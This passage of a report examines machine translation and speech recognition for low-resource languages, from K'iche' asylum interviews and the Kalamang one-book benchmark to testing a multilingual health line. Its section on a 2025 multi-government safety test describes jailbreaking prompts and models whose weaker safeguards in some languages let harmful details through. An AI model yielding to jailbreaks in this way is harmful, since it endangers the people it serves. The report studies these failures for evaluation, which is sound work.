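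A missing interpreter can also be easier to prove on appeal than a mistranslation. In September 2021, a federal appeals court found that an immigration judge had denied an asylum seeker due process by failing to assess properly whether the person needed an interpreter. In such a case, the lawyer can point to something that did not happen in the hearing, but challenging a mistranslation requires the original words, someone who understands them and an argument that the error mattered. If an agency keeps only the English text, a later correction can look as if the applicant changed their story. Keeping the original recording would make these errors much easier to prove.

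But some people may never get a hearing they could appeal. Sarah Gavigan, an immigration lawyer, told Mission Local that border agents immediately deport people who cannot make themselves understood. Those people may also have little evidence of what they tried to say. Bard College's *Linguistic Refoulement* (2022) describes a dissertation that uses the term "linguistic refoulement" for returning someone to danger because of missing language protections.

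Gonzales got out of detention, but the asylum application on his record left out crucial parts of his story. The private lawyer who filed it had consulted him in Spanish, which he only partly understands. His new lawyer expects the "terrible asylum application" to keep affecting his case.

### The K'iche' translation project

Katy Felkner, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, and her supervisor Jonathan May tried to build a translator for K'iche', which has about a million speakers. They wanted legal aid groups that cannot afford interpreters to be able to use its rough translations when preparing people for asylum interviews. Felkner's long-term goal was to translate speech directly between a lawyer and a client, but the project began with text.

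*Lost in Translation at the Border* (Dawson, 2022) reports about 15,000 English–K'iche' sentence pairs and 8,000 Spanish–K'iche' pairs, compared with 13 million for the Spanish–English model. Much of the available K'iche' text was from the Bible, which is poor training data for translating police reports or statements about gang threats.

Felkner used several methods to get more out of this data. She started with a model that translated English into Spanish and trained it further to translate K'iche' into Spanish, so that it did not have to learn translation from scratch. She also wrote rules, based on grammar books from the 1970s, that a program could use to build new K'iche' sentences from dictionary words. The model would learn basic grammar from these artificial sentences and then meaning from real ones. She was also testing a program that swapped nouns in Bible sentences and corrected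 the grammar around them.

Felkner said that starting from the English–Spanish model worked, but neither Dawson nor the Daily Trojan's *Ph.D. student decodes language barriers* gives any scores. The Daily Trojan article quotes Felkner as still working on "a decent system". None of the researchers spoke K'iche', so they could not judge the translations themselves.

*Curated Datasets and Neural Models for Machine Translation of Informal Registers* (Lou, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2024) reports translation scores for all three languages. Lou and colleagues collected example sentences from Mayan dictionaries and vocabularies because these sentences are closer to everyday speech than religious texts are. They trained one model on existing texts, mostly from the Bible and the Jehovah's Witnesses' website, and another on the same texts plus some of the everyday sentences. They tested both on 1,000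 other everyday sentences per language. The table shows both models' BLEU scores, out of 100.

| Language | Everyday sentences used in training | Into Spanish: without them | Into Spanish: with them | From Spanish: without them | From Spanish: with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mam | 1,093 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| K'iche' | 632 | 3.0 | 7.8 | 5.7 | 10.1 |
| Q'anjob'al | 1,014 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 7.1 |
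| Tzeltal | 17,000 | 1.8 | 70.0 | 2.3 | 64.1 |

None of the scores for the three Guatemalan languages suggests a usable translation. Ticona and Anastasopoulos treated 30 on a similar scale as the minimum for keeping a text's meaning. The first K'iche' model was trained on about 92,000 sentence pairs, more than eleven times as many as Felkner had in Spanish and K'iche', but scored only 3.0 when translating into Spanish.

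Training on everyday sentences helped far more than their number would suggest, although part of the gain must come from testing on the same kind of text. The scores for Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico, are probably also too high, because its training and test sentences came from a single dictionary and some may be very similar. The models were small, and current models may do better.

A more basic weakness of artificial sentences is that a model can learn their patterns and still barely translate what people write. In *Data Synthesis and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Low-Resource NMT*, Chulzhanov, Eberhardt and Mukherjee (2026) turned Q'eqchi' dictionaries into a large artificial dataset and trained a translation model on it. The model scored 42.02 on artificial sentences and 0.59 on real ones. Felkner's plan to finish with real sentences should reduce this problem, but those sentences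 came largely from the Bible.

### Whether a new language displaces interpreters

Adding a language such as Mam or K'iche' to a translation tool could leave speakers worse off if officers rely on poor translations instead of calling interpreters, as they have to when the tool lacks the language. When Google added 24 languages in 2022, it acknowledged that their translation quality "still lags far behind" that of its established languages, but an officer choosing from a menu may not know this.

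In August 2025, the government confirmed that new ICE recruits no longer had to take a five-week Spanish course, and said that a "more robust translation service" had replaced it (The Intercept, *ICE Removes Spanish-Language Training Requirement for New Recruits*, 2025). Three months later, ICE had still not bought the technology, two officials told NBC News (*ICE has not yet purchased translation technology promised for new agents*, 2025). The Azure tool was already in use by then, according to the inventory, but it may be a separate product, since the promised technology was for arrests in the field.

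In March 2025, President Trump revoked an order that required federal agencies to give people with limited English meaningful access to their services.

Human interpreting continues, however. The Justice Department has signed a contract worth $875 million over up to seven years for the immigration courts, which includes interpreters in person, by phone and by video (Slator's *US-Based SOS International Bags USD 875M DOJ Language Services Contract*). ICE's use of its professional language line rose by 13% in the 2024 financial year. These figures cover all languages, so they don't show whether officials call fewer Mam interpreters now that Google Translate includes Mam. The concern is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it yet.

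Refusing to use a weak tool also has drawbacks. People can be held in detention while they wait for an interpreter, and legal aid groups may be unable to take clients they cannot talk to. Dawson cites a study in which asylum seekers with a lawyer won 74% of their cases and those without one won 13%, though part of this difference may be because lawyers choose stronger cases. Mission Local reports that Q'eqchi' speakers had a lawyer in 39% of cases and Mandarin speakers in 79%.

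Human interpreters make serious mistakes too. The Center for American Progress describes a Mayan woman who said she had had trouble in Guatemala because of her "blouses". She meant that people persecuted her for wearing a *huipil*, a traditional Mayan blouse, but the interpreter did not convey this, and the US deported her. Translation software would probably have missed her meaning too, but an interpreter can ask a speaker what she means.

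The effect of the software depends on whether officers try it before or after requesting an interpreter. In 2019, ICE's contractor filled more than half of the 329 requests for Mam interpreters, so at most 164 failed. Rough translation software could have helped in those cases without replacing anyone. If officers had tried it first, it could also have replaced an interpreter in the other 165 or more cases.

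The risk also depends on what the translation is used for. A legal aid office could use a rough translator to find out that a caller has a hearing on Tuesday and needs a Mam interpreter, and then confirm this with the court. Using one to translate an asylum statement is much riskier, because a judge may compare every later account with that translation.

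## Kalamang: adding a missing language after training

Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, a Papuan language of eastern Indonesia, and it has almost no presence on the web, so a model is unlikely to learn much of it during training. But the linguist Eline Visser has published a dictionary and a 500-page grammar of Kalamang, which researchers can use to test whether a model can learn a new language after training. The results so far suggest that a model with no ability in Kalamang can produce poor or middling translations of short sentences when given the right material in the prompt.

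### Translating from one book

*A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test, which is usually called Machine Translation from One Book, or MTOB. The prompt contains Visser's grammar, a list of Kalamang words with English meanings, and 375 sentences with translations, by the count in *Cartridges* (2025). The model then translates 50 new sentences into Kalamang and 50 others into English. The model itself does not change, so it can use Kalamang only while the material is in the prompt.

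The grammar explains its examples word by word. In *bal se sor=at na*, for instance, *bal* is "dog", *sor* is "fish", *na* is "consume", and the ending *=at* marks the fish as the thing eaten. A model that finds these words and the ending elsewhere in the prompt can work out a new sentence about a dog and a fish.

The table uses chrF, which is chrF++ without the comparison of whole words. The Llama 4 figures come from Microsoft's copy of Meta's model card.

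| Translator | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model in 2023 | 45.8 | 44.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout, full book | 39.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, half the book | 54.0 | 46.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, full book | 50.8 | 46.7 |
| Person who learned from the same material | 57.0 | 51.6 |

Maverick scored within about six points of the human learner, who was not a Kalamang speaker, so the human score is not an upper limit. Both Llama models translated into Kalamang slightly better with half the book than with all of it.

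Small differences in the table mean little because the test has only 50 sentences. If sentence scores typically lie 20 points from the average, the average has a standard error of 20 / √50 = 2.8 points. Maverick's two-point lead over the 2023 model when translating into English could easily be chance.

Everyone scored higher translating into Kalamang than into English, although models usually translate out of a rare language better than into it. This is probably because of how the translations were scored. The Kalamang words come straight from the word list, so they match the reference translation letter for letter, while a correct English translation can be worded in many ways and may differ from the reference.

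### Explanations or example sentences

A grammar book contains both explanations and translated examples, and the original test did not separate them. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated them and gave each part to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored the translations with chrF++, so their scores are not directly comparable with those above.

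| Material in the prompt | Approximate words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Book's examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Book's explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentences | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Book's sentences, word list and 400 more sentences | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |

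The examples make up less than a fifth of the book, but for translation into English they worked as well alone as the whole book did. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher. Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, since the explanations contain some Kalamang words that the examples lack. Across their prompts, the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt predicted the score well in both directions. This is a correlation, so it does not rule out a small benefit from the explanations themselves.

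Gemini already had some ability in Guarani, a language of Paraguay, and giving it a grammar book made its translations into Guarani worse. Its score fell from 26.6 with no material to 22.2 with the whole book.

They also objected that the test's sentences are short and easy, that the human learner may have kept learning from the test sentences, and that Visser wrote the grammar for linguists rather than for people who want to speak Kalamang. They could not recruit proficient Kalamang speakers for their own study, so nobody who knows the language judged the translations.

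Later work mostly supports them. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, trained small models to make better use of such material. For each sentence, the prompt contained matching dictionary entries, a few translated sentences and two passages from a grammar. The model wrote several translations, and each earned a reward r equal to its chrF score. Training then made a translation more or less likely according to how it compared with the rest of its group:

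advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

The training languages did not include Kalamang, so the model could improve on it only by learning to use the prompt. The 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 raised its score for translating into Kalamang from 25.6 to 34.6. In repeat training runs that each left out one kind of material, the score was 8.4 points lower without the dictionary, 7.3 lower without the sentences, and only 1.5 lower without the grammar.

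In one example, a model given no material on the language translated a Kalamang sentence meaning "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold" as "Rustam sees and hears the sound", which got only the name right. With the full prompt, the translation was "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold."

The best evidence that grammar explanations help comes from a different task. *LingGym* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) took sentences from 18 grammars, removed a word from each and gave models four options for the missing word. Adding the paragraph that introduces the sentence in the grammar raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 32B from 48% to 66%. So a model can apply an explanation when it gets exactly the right one. Šnajdr and colleagues chose their passages by matching shared sequences of text, which may often miss the relevant rule, so a better search might make the grammar more useful. For now, someone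 who wants translation should collect a dictionary and translated sentences before paying for a grammar.

### Whether models have already seen the book

Visser's grammar appeared in 2022 under an open licence, and Llama 4's training data runs to August 2024. Meta may therefore have trained Llama 4 on the book before testing it. A score with no book in the prompt would help show whether it did, but the model card does not include one.

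Yang and colleagues looked for signs of such contamination by giving models only the incomplete sentence and the four options. Every model scored between 30% and 44%, above the 25% expected from guessing, and they took this as evidence that the models had seen some of the languages in training. This is weak evidence about Kalamang, because the figures pool all 18 languages, and a third of the sentences are in Pichi, a creole with mostly English vocabulary, or Papuan Malay, which is close to Indonesian. A model could do well on those sentences without having read a grammar of either language.

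Small models, at least, still seem to have almost no command of Kalamang. Before its extra training, the Qwen model scored 14.7 when translating into Kalamang without reference material. There seem to be no comparable figures for the current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are far larger and have probably memorised more.

A model's score is meaningless if it has memorised the test sentences. A model that has only read the grammar may really be better at Kalamang, but its score is less useful for predicting how well it will handle the next language, whose grammar may exist only on paper. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) dealt with this by using Kanuri, a language of the Lake Chad region, and scanning a 373-page grammar from 1981 that nobody had digitised. Translated sentences were the most useful material for Kanuri too.

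### New vocabulary and further training

Kalamang uses Latin letters, so any tokeniser can represent it. A book in the prompt may not help with a script missing from the vocabulary, because the book's example sentences also turn into unknown tokens or long runs of bytes.

Developers can instead add entries to the vocabulary of a finished model. Every token has an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The procedure has four steps:

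1. Build new tokens from text in the missing language.
2. Add an embedding for each one. With 5,000 new tokens and 4,096 numbers per embedding, this means about 20 million new numbers, which is little in a model with billions.
3. Choose starting values, either at random or from tokens the model already has.
4. Train the model further on text in the language, so that the new embeddings acquire a meaning.

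Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues developed ways to do this with little text in *UNKs Everywhere* (2020). They worked with mBERT, the model that replaced nearly every Odia word with a placeholder. One method copied the embeddings of tokens that the old and new vocabularies shared, such as numbers and names. Another split the table of embeddings E into two smaller tables:

E ≈ F × G

F holds a short list of numbers for each token, and G, which all tokens share, expands each list to full length. Adapting to a new script meant keeping G and learning only new rows of F, which left much less to learn. Both methods clearly improved results in scripts absent from mBERT's training data.

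In *When Being Unseen from mBERT Is Just the Beginning* (2021), Muller, Anastasopoulos and colleagues studied why some languages missing from mBERT's training data are easy to add and others are not. Faroese, which uses Latin letters and has well-resourced relatives, was easy. Uyghur was hard, even though mBERT had been trained on the related language Turkish, because Uyghur uses Arabic letters and Turkish uses Latin ones. Converting the Uyghur text to Latin letters made it much easier for the model to use what it had learned from Turkish.

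These experiments are old, and mBERT could not hold a conversation. The closest current successor is Meta's *Omnilingual MT*, which includes a version of Llama 3 with double the vocabulary and further training in many languages. This took a large company's computers and data, but a developer who wants to add one language can work at a much smaller scale. Aycock and colleagues trained the translation model NLLB on about 1,600 Kalamang sentences for an hour on one graphics processor (GPU). It scored 38.7 into Kalamang and 36.9 into English, while Gemini, given the same sentences in its prompt, scored 33.4 and 38.5.

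Further training on some languages can make a model worse at others. Šnajdr and colleagues also trained Qwen in the ordinary way, by having it imitate correct translations, mostly from varieties of Romansh. Its score on two Romansh varieties outside the training data rose from 32 to 55. Its score for translating into Dinka, an unrelated language of South Sudan, fell from 16 to 5, even with a dictionary and example sentences in the prompt. Training with rewards raised the Dinka score to 23, which is still very low.

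A program can also make extra training sentences, as in the K'iche' project. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) describes a system that changes one word in a real sentence and has a language model adjust the rest using rules from the grammar. It turned a Kalamang sentence meaning "They hugged the scared woman" into one that should mean "They hugged the good woman". But it replaced *sem=ten*, the phrase for "scared", with *sem=bes*. If *sem* is the part that means "scared", as it seems to be, the new sentence does not match its translation. It would take someone who knows Kalamang to catch such errors.

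### Adding speech with a few recordings

Omnilingual ASR, the Meta system that did best on one of the two Irish test sets, can transcribe new languages without retraining. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes how one version of the model was trained on groups of recordings in the same language. In each group, every recording but the last came with a transcript, and the model had to transcribe the last one. This taught it to pick up a language's spelling from examples. A speaker of a missing language can now give this version five or ten recordings with transcripts, then a new recording to transcribe.

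To test this, Meta left 32 languages out of the training data and measured the model's *character error rate*, which is like word error rate but counts letters instead of words. The average was 31.0% without examples, 17.6% with five, and 14.4% with ten. German was one of the 32 languages. Without examples, the model wrote *was kommt als nächstes* ("what comes next") as *vas komt als nekstes*. With examples, it spelled the phrase correctly.

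An error rate of 14.4% is still high. If errors in each letter were independent, a five-letter word would be right only 0.856⁵ = 46% of the time. Errors tend to cluster, so the real share of correct words is probably higher, but a clinic would still have to check every transcript.

A language that is really missing may also be harder than these 32. Half of them were well-resourced, and German has close relatives that stayed in the training data. Meta separately tested a model on spontaneous speech in languages it had never been trained on. Without examples, the model had an error rate of 47.0%. Training it on recordings in those languages reduced the error rate to 22.6%.

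With more recordings, a developer can train a version for one language. Keren and colleagues tried this in 11 languages that the system already covered but had little data for, and the results varied a lot. Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, and Eloyi, a language of Nigeria, each had 7.6 hours of transcribed speech. Training cut the smallest model's error rate from 19.2% to 5.5% in Dhivehi but only from 33.5% to 32.5% in Eloyi. *WaxalNet* (2026) found similar variation in spontaneous speech from 19 African languages. Further training cut Omnilingual ASR's average word error rate from 52.3% to 31.5%, but in Lingala an older Meta model with no extra training did slightly better than any of the trained models.

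The system still cannot support some languages, however many recordings it gets. It writes one character at a time from a list of 9,812, so it cannot write a script whose characters are not on the list. It also needs transcripts in a writing system that the community uses, which excludes many oral languages and all signed ones.

### Data, skill and money

| Route | Language material | Skill | Computing |
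|---|---|---|---|
| Material in the prompt | Word list and several hundred translated sentences, ideally a grammar | Preparing text | No training, but a long prompt for every request |
| Training a translation model | 1,200 to 1,600 translated sentences | Programming | One GPU for an hour |
| New vocabulary | Enough text to build and train new tokens | Machine learning | One GPU to a large cluster |
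| Omnilingual ASR with examples | Five or ten transcribed recordings | Running an open model | One large GPU, no training |
| Omnilingual ASR with training | 5 to 10 hours of transcribed speech | Machine learning | 32 GPUs for an hour |

Putting reference material in the prompt is the easiest method to try, but it can be the most expensive to keep using. The book's most useful chapters for translating Kalamang come to about 100,000 tokens. At $3 per million tokens, they would add 30 cents to every request, or $3,000 a month for a service with 10,000 monthly requests. Many providers charge less for text sent repeatedly. *Cartridges* reduces the cost by training a compact substitute for the book that the model can reuse, and *SIEVE* (2026) trains the material into the model itself.

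In the other routes, people's time costs more than computing. If a GPU costs $3 an hour, training the small speech model costs about $100. Transcribing ten hours of recordings costs $1,500 if each hour of speech takes ten hours to transcribe and the work pays $15 an hour. Kalamang is also unusual in having a linguist who spent years documenting it.

Checking the data also costs money. Meta paid local organisations to record speakers of hundreds of languages, then had other speakers check samples in 206 of them. In 20 of those 206 languages, some of the material had the wrong language code.

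### Whose language it is

All of these routes assume that the speakers want their language added. Aycock and colleagues write that they rely on the "continued consent" of the Kalamang community. The open licence on Visser's grammar lets anyone copy and adapt the book, but it comes from the author and publisher and does not show that the community agrees to every later use.

A community can take control of the technology for its own language, as has happened with Māori. Te Hiku Media is a charitable media organisation that belongs to five *iwi* (tribes) in the far north of New Zealand, according to RNZ (2024), the country's public radio broadcaster. It built its first speech recognition systems using 3,500 hours of audio from native speakers, according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Its Papa Reo project, which has seven years of government funding, is meant to let smaller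 Indigenous communities build such tools while keeping control of their data (*Teaching the machines to speak*, Indigenous Business Review).

Te Hiku objects to other people deciding how Indigenous recordings are used. After OpenAI included Māori in Whisper, members of the Papa Reo team asked in 2023 who had given companies the right to build and release models from such recordings. *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika*, a journal article about the organisation, attributes this caution to a history of outsiders using Indigenous knowledge and data without consent, payment or recognition.

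An agreement can limit how recordings are used. For example, the conditions for access to recordings that RNZ published in September 2024 prohibit both making money from that access and any reuse beyond what the parties have agreed. They also call for a review of how well the tools handle dialects and old names.

Such limits are hard to enforce once a model is public. Keren and colleagues released Omnilingual ASR openly so that communities could adapt it, and they acknowledge that others could use it for surveillance or unwanted moderation. They paid speakers for recordings, but note that payment can pressure poor communities to take part.

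Because the model is openly released, a community that wants control can run it on its own computer and never send its recordings to a company. A Kalamang dictionary in a chatbot's prompt, by contrast, goes to the provider with every request. But the open release also lets an outsider with ten transcribed recordings add the language without asking anyone who speaks it.

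## Deciding whether a model is fit for a language community

Suppose a regional health authority plans an information line where an AI model answers residents' questions about symptoms, medicines and clinics. Of the residents, 70% speak language A, 25% speak B and 5% speak C. In a trial, speakers of A judged 95% of the answers in their language acceptable, and speakers of B judged 80% acceptable. The model cannot write C, so it replied to C speakers with fluent text in another language, and they judged none of those answers acceptable.

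If all residents ask equally often, the share of acceptable answers is:

0.70 × 95% + 0.25 × 80% + 0.05 × 0% = 86.5%

The authority might leave C out of the test because the model does not support it. The other two languages make up 95% of the questions, so the average rises:

(0.70 × 95% + 0.25 × 80%) / 0.95 = 91.1%

### Why a gap counts as a failure

The authority already knows that C's score is zero, because C speakers will ask questions and get useless answers. Leaving C out treats its score as missing data, a value that exists but was never recorded. Statisticians can safely ignore missing values when those values would probably have resembled the rest. Here that would mean assuming that C would have scored 91.1%, well above B.

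If nobody has tested the model in C, its score there is unknown, but the authority can give a range for the average, from 86.5% if every answer in C failed to 91.5% if every answer was acceptable. The 91.1% figure is therefore close to the best possible case. When deciding whether to open the line, the authority should treat an untested language as one that has not passed.

The same mistake can recur after launch, because people who get nonsense stop asking questions. If half of the C speakers give up, the average over the remaining questions rises to 88.7%, although no answer has improved. Monthly figures should therefore weight each language by how many residents speak it, not by how many questions they ask.

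### What the average hides

Even the correct figure of 86.5% cannot show whether the line is fit for each community. The table shows what happens to 10,000 questions, about a month's worth for a busy line.

| Language | Questions | Unacceptable answers | Share of all unacceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7,000 | 350 | 26% |
| B | 2,500 | 500 | 37% |
| C | 500 | 500 | 37% |

C speakers are 5% of the residents and get 37% of the bad answers. B speakers get just as many in total, but they have a fair chance of getting a good answer if they rephrase the question.

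Raising A's score from 95% to 100% would lift the average from 86.5% to 90.0%, and so would raising C's from zero to 70%. An authority that had promised to improve its average could do so while ignoring C completely. A model that scored 86.5% in all three languages would have the same average as this one, but C speakers would have a usable service. The authority therefore has to decide about each language separately.

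### Six checks

The checks below roughly follow the order in which a message passes through the system. The early ones take little effort, and failing one often makes the later ones pointless.

| Check | To pass | If the language fails |
|---|---|---|
| Typing, encoding and display | Residents can enter and read the text, and the tokeniser preserves it | No text service; speech may still work |
| Recognition | The system identifies the language or lets users set it | Restrict: ask users to choose their language |
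| Output | Replies come back in the language | No model-written replies to residents |
| Quality | Speakers find enough answers acceptable and serious errors rare | Restrict to the tasks that pass; if none pass, do not deploy |
| Safety layer | Filters and warnings work on messages in the language | No free-form answers, only ones that people wrote in advance |
| Human alternative | Residents can reach someone who speaks the language | No use where a wrong answer could injure someone |

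A model fails the first check if its tokenizer turns the language's text into unknown tokens. It passes if the tokenizer falls back to bytes instead, though the authority may have to shorten conversations or choose another model. Failing the second check rules out deployment only if the system overrides the user's choice of language.

A few sample replies are not enough to check whether a model replies in the right language. Mukherjee and colleagues note that even top models such as the older GPT-4o scored between 96% and 98% on a test of this. ChatGPT receives more than two billion queries a day, so a 2% failure rate would mean over 40 million replies a day in the wrong language. On the health line, the same rate would affect 50 of the 2,500 questions in B.

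For the quality check, the authority needs speakers of B and questions that B speakers actually ask. Translating a test from another language is cheaper and makes scores comparable, but it also carries over the other country's assumptions. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 28% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used English exam for language models, need knowledge of a particular culture, and that 84.9% of the exam's geography questions concern only North America or Europe. A translated health test could similarly leave out local clinics, foods and remedies. The paper recommends using both translated tests and tests written in the language itself.

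A service can handle a language well and still fail the safety check, as Facebook did in Oromo. On a health line, the safety layer also has to detect messages about an overdose or suicide and pass them to a person. If the safety layer works only in language A, the authority should not let the model chat freely in language B.

An interpreter service counts as a human alternative only if someone answers the phone. C speakers can easily test a claim that the service is available by calling at different hours, including at night, and recording how long they wait.

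### How many test questions are enough

Suppose testers ask the model 300 questions in B and find no serious errors, meaning answers that could lead someone to real harm. If the true rate of serious errors is p and the questions are independent of one another, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still give a clean test 5% of the time is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 300 = 1%

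If n trials produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 / n, at the usual 95% confidence level (the *rule of three*). A test of 300 questions with no serious errors is therefore compatible with 25 serious errors in every 2,500 questions from B speakers. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the authority would need a test of 3,000 questions with no serious errors. A single serious error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

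Each language needs its own 300 questions, because a sample drawn in proportion to the population gives the weakest evidence about the smallest community. If the authority drew 300 questions this way, 210 would be in A, 75 in B and 15 in C. Even if it found no serious errors, the true rate of such errors could be as high as about 4% in B and 18% in C.

The rule also depends on how people run the test. Three hundred rewordings of ten questions are closer to ten independent trials than to 300. If the speakers who check the answers catch only two of every three serious errors, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 1% to 1.5%. Two speakers who each spend five minutes on every answer need 50 hours to check all 300. A health authority can spare that time, but a small clinic may not be able to.

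### The 2025 joint government test

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which government AI safety institutes and official bodies from eight countries and the European Union tried to test safety in ten languages at once. Singapore led the exercise and ran the tests in every language: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

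The full English set had 699 prompts in five categories: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and *jailbreaking*, which means tricking a model into ignoring its instructions. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, though some languages got only part of the set. They gave the prompts to two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model and human speakers then judged the answers.

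On average, people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results were mostly slightly worse in other languages than in English, and protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreaking prompts acceptably. In Kiswahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 percentage points, so a developer could not infer one model's safety from the other's.

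Cantonese shows why the order of the checks matters. Neither of the two models listed it as supported. The first answered 50% of the prompts entirely in English, 42% in Mandarin and 7% in a mixture of Cantonese and Mandarin. The second answered 3% in English, 43% in Mandarin and 42% in the mixture. So at most 1% of the first model's answers and 12% of the second's were fully in Cantonese. Yet the Canadian team that judged the answers found the safety results reasonably good, with no significant difference between Cantonese and English in how often answers were unacceptable. A deployer who saw only the safety score would not know that the models rarely answered fully in Cantonese. Many Cantonese speakers can read written Mandarin, so the replies were of more use to them than they would be to C speakers.

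A model can get a better safety score by misunderstanding a prompt. In one French test, the model was told not to discuss space travel and then asked to decode a scrambled question about the Moon landing. It misread the question as one about the world's largest country, and the judges had to count its answer as acceptable. By this standard, a model that wrote nonsense in the community's language would look very safe. The institutes added a "not applicable" label for some cases like this.

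The automatic judge was a poor substitute for speakers. It disagreed with them on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful details. It also did not flag a Farsi answer that advised someone whose neighbour was making unlicensed guns to speak to the neighbour directly, although the English answer advised against this. A judge that is wrong this often cannot be relied on to find serious errors that occur in 1% of answers.

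For most languages, only a few people checked the answers, and the reported results come from a single run. The Farsi prompts were in formal language, which people may not use in a chat. The exercise did not cover health advice or speech, and both models are now old.

The exercise also provides little evidence about unsupported languages, because the institutes chose languages that their own staff could read, and all ten have many speakers. A community without a government institute that employs its speakers has no obvious way to take part in such a test. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined who did what in this exercise and two others. They found that Kenya's institute, the only African member of the network, labelled and analysed the Kiswahili answers, but they found no record of it running a model in any of the three exercises. Canada's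 role was similar, so national wealth does not fully explain the pattern. The researchers could not tell whether the two institutes had chosen these roles.

Being able to run the tests matters because a result goes out of date when the model changes. If the Kenyan team could only label answers that Singapore had generated, it could not repeat the test on a new model by itself. Adan and colleagues found one later exercise, on AI agents in July 2025, and no published joint exercise after that. Automatic scoring in the July exercise was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

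### Refusing or serving

The health authority still has to decide what the line should do when a C speaker calls. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that when a model cannot reliably support a language, it should openly refuse and also suggest a better-supported language, ask for clarification or direct the person to a human. Their main reason is that fluent text makes the failure hard to notice. Someone who gets a refusal at least knows to look for help elsewhere.

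The 203-language test showed that deployers cannot rely on a model to refuse by itself. The system also has to recognise C before it can refuse, and a refusal in A does not help someone who reads only C. The authority would have to build the refusal outside the model, for example with a menu option for C and a message recorded by a C speaker.

Refusing to answer in an unsupported language can leave people without help. If a mother calls about her child's fever at two in the morning and the interpreters start at nine, a referral does not answer her question, whereas a rough answer might tell her to go to hospital. A provider also loses very little by refusing, so it has less reason to improve its support for the language. Mukherjee and colleagues accept that refusing does not fully substitute for supporting a language.

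Much of the disagreement is about how harmful a wrong answer would be compared with how useful a right one would be. If g is the share of useful answers and h the share of harmful ones, serving people does more good than leaving them with nothing when:

g × benefit of a useful answer > h × harm of a harmful answer

Suppose a later model gives useful answers to 60% of questions in C and harmful ones to 5%. Serving is then better than not serving if a harmful answer does less than twelve times as much damage as a useful one does good. This is easily true for clinic hours, where the damage is a wasted bus journey, but probably not for the dose of a child's medicine. A working interpreter line weakens the case for serving, because people could get help without the model. The authority's present model never gives a useful answer in C, so g is zero and there is no benefit to weigh against the harm.

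Partial ability can still be useful if the service relies only on the part that works. If the health line's model can read C but not write it, it could sort incoming messages by topic and send back a leaflet that a person has translated. When the model picks the wrong topic, the resident gets a correct leaflet about something else and can tell that it does not answer the question. The authority would first have to check that the model sorts C messages much better than chance. It should also keep urgent messages out of this system, because a sorting mistake could delay help.

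Another option is to translate C into A, let the model answer and translate the answer back. Mukherjee and colleagues think that such approaches can never be an appropriate general solution, however good translation gets. Their view seems too strong for a question about opening hours. But with medical questions, each of the two translations can add an error that neither the resident nor the model's operator sees.

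Mukherjee and colleagues agree that refusals may need to depend on the task. They write that they "do have a concrete answer" about how to balance harm against usefulness, but they never give one, so the sentence may be missing a "not". The balance also depends on the community, and C speakers should have a say in it. They know better than the authority how many of them can get by in A and what people do now when no interpreter is available.

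### A decision for each language

On these results, the authority could open the line in A for general questions if the serious-error test and the safety check also go well. The 95% score is an average, so the 350 bad answers may be concentrated in one topic, such as medicines. If so, the authority should send questions on that topic to a nurse.

In B, the line should start with restrictions. The authority could score the 300 test questions by task and might find that the model gets 95% of the questions about clinics right but only 60% of those about medicines. It could then let the model handle clinic questions and send the others to staff who speak B. If the model fails the safety check in B, the line should give residents only answers that people wrote in advance.

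In C, the model should not write replies to residents. The menu should offer C and connect callers who choose it to an interpreter, or play a recorded message about emergencies when nobody is available. If no interpreter is ever available, the authority can still offer the recording and translated leaflets, but it should not describe the line as serving all residents.

Opening the line for speakers of A and B need not make C speakers worse off, as long as the existing phone service stays open. If the authority plans to pay for the line by closing that service, the closure should wait, because C speakers would lose the only help they have. If they can keep the phone service, delaying the whole project for their sake would be harder to justify.

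The decision applies to one version of one model. When the supplier changes the model, the authority has to repeat the tests, especially in B, because performance can fall most in weaker languages, as it did for Yoruba in Anthropic's scores. A new model might also be able to write C, so someone should test whether it can.

### What providers could publish

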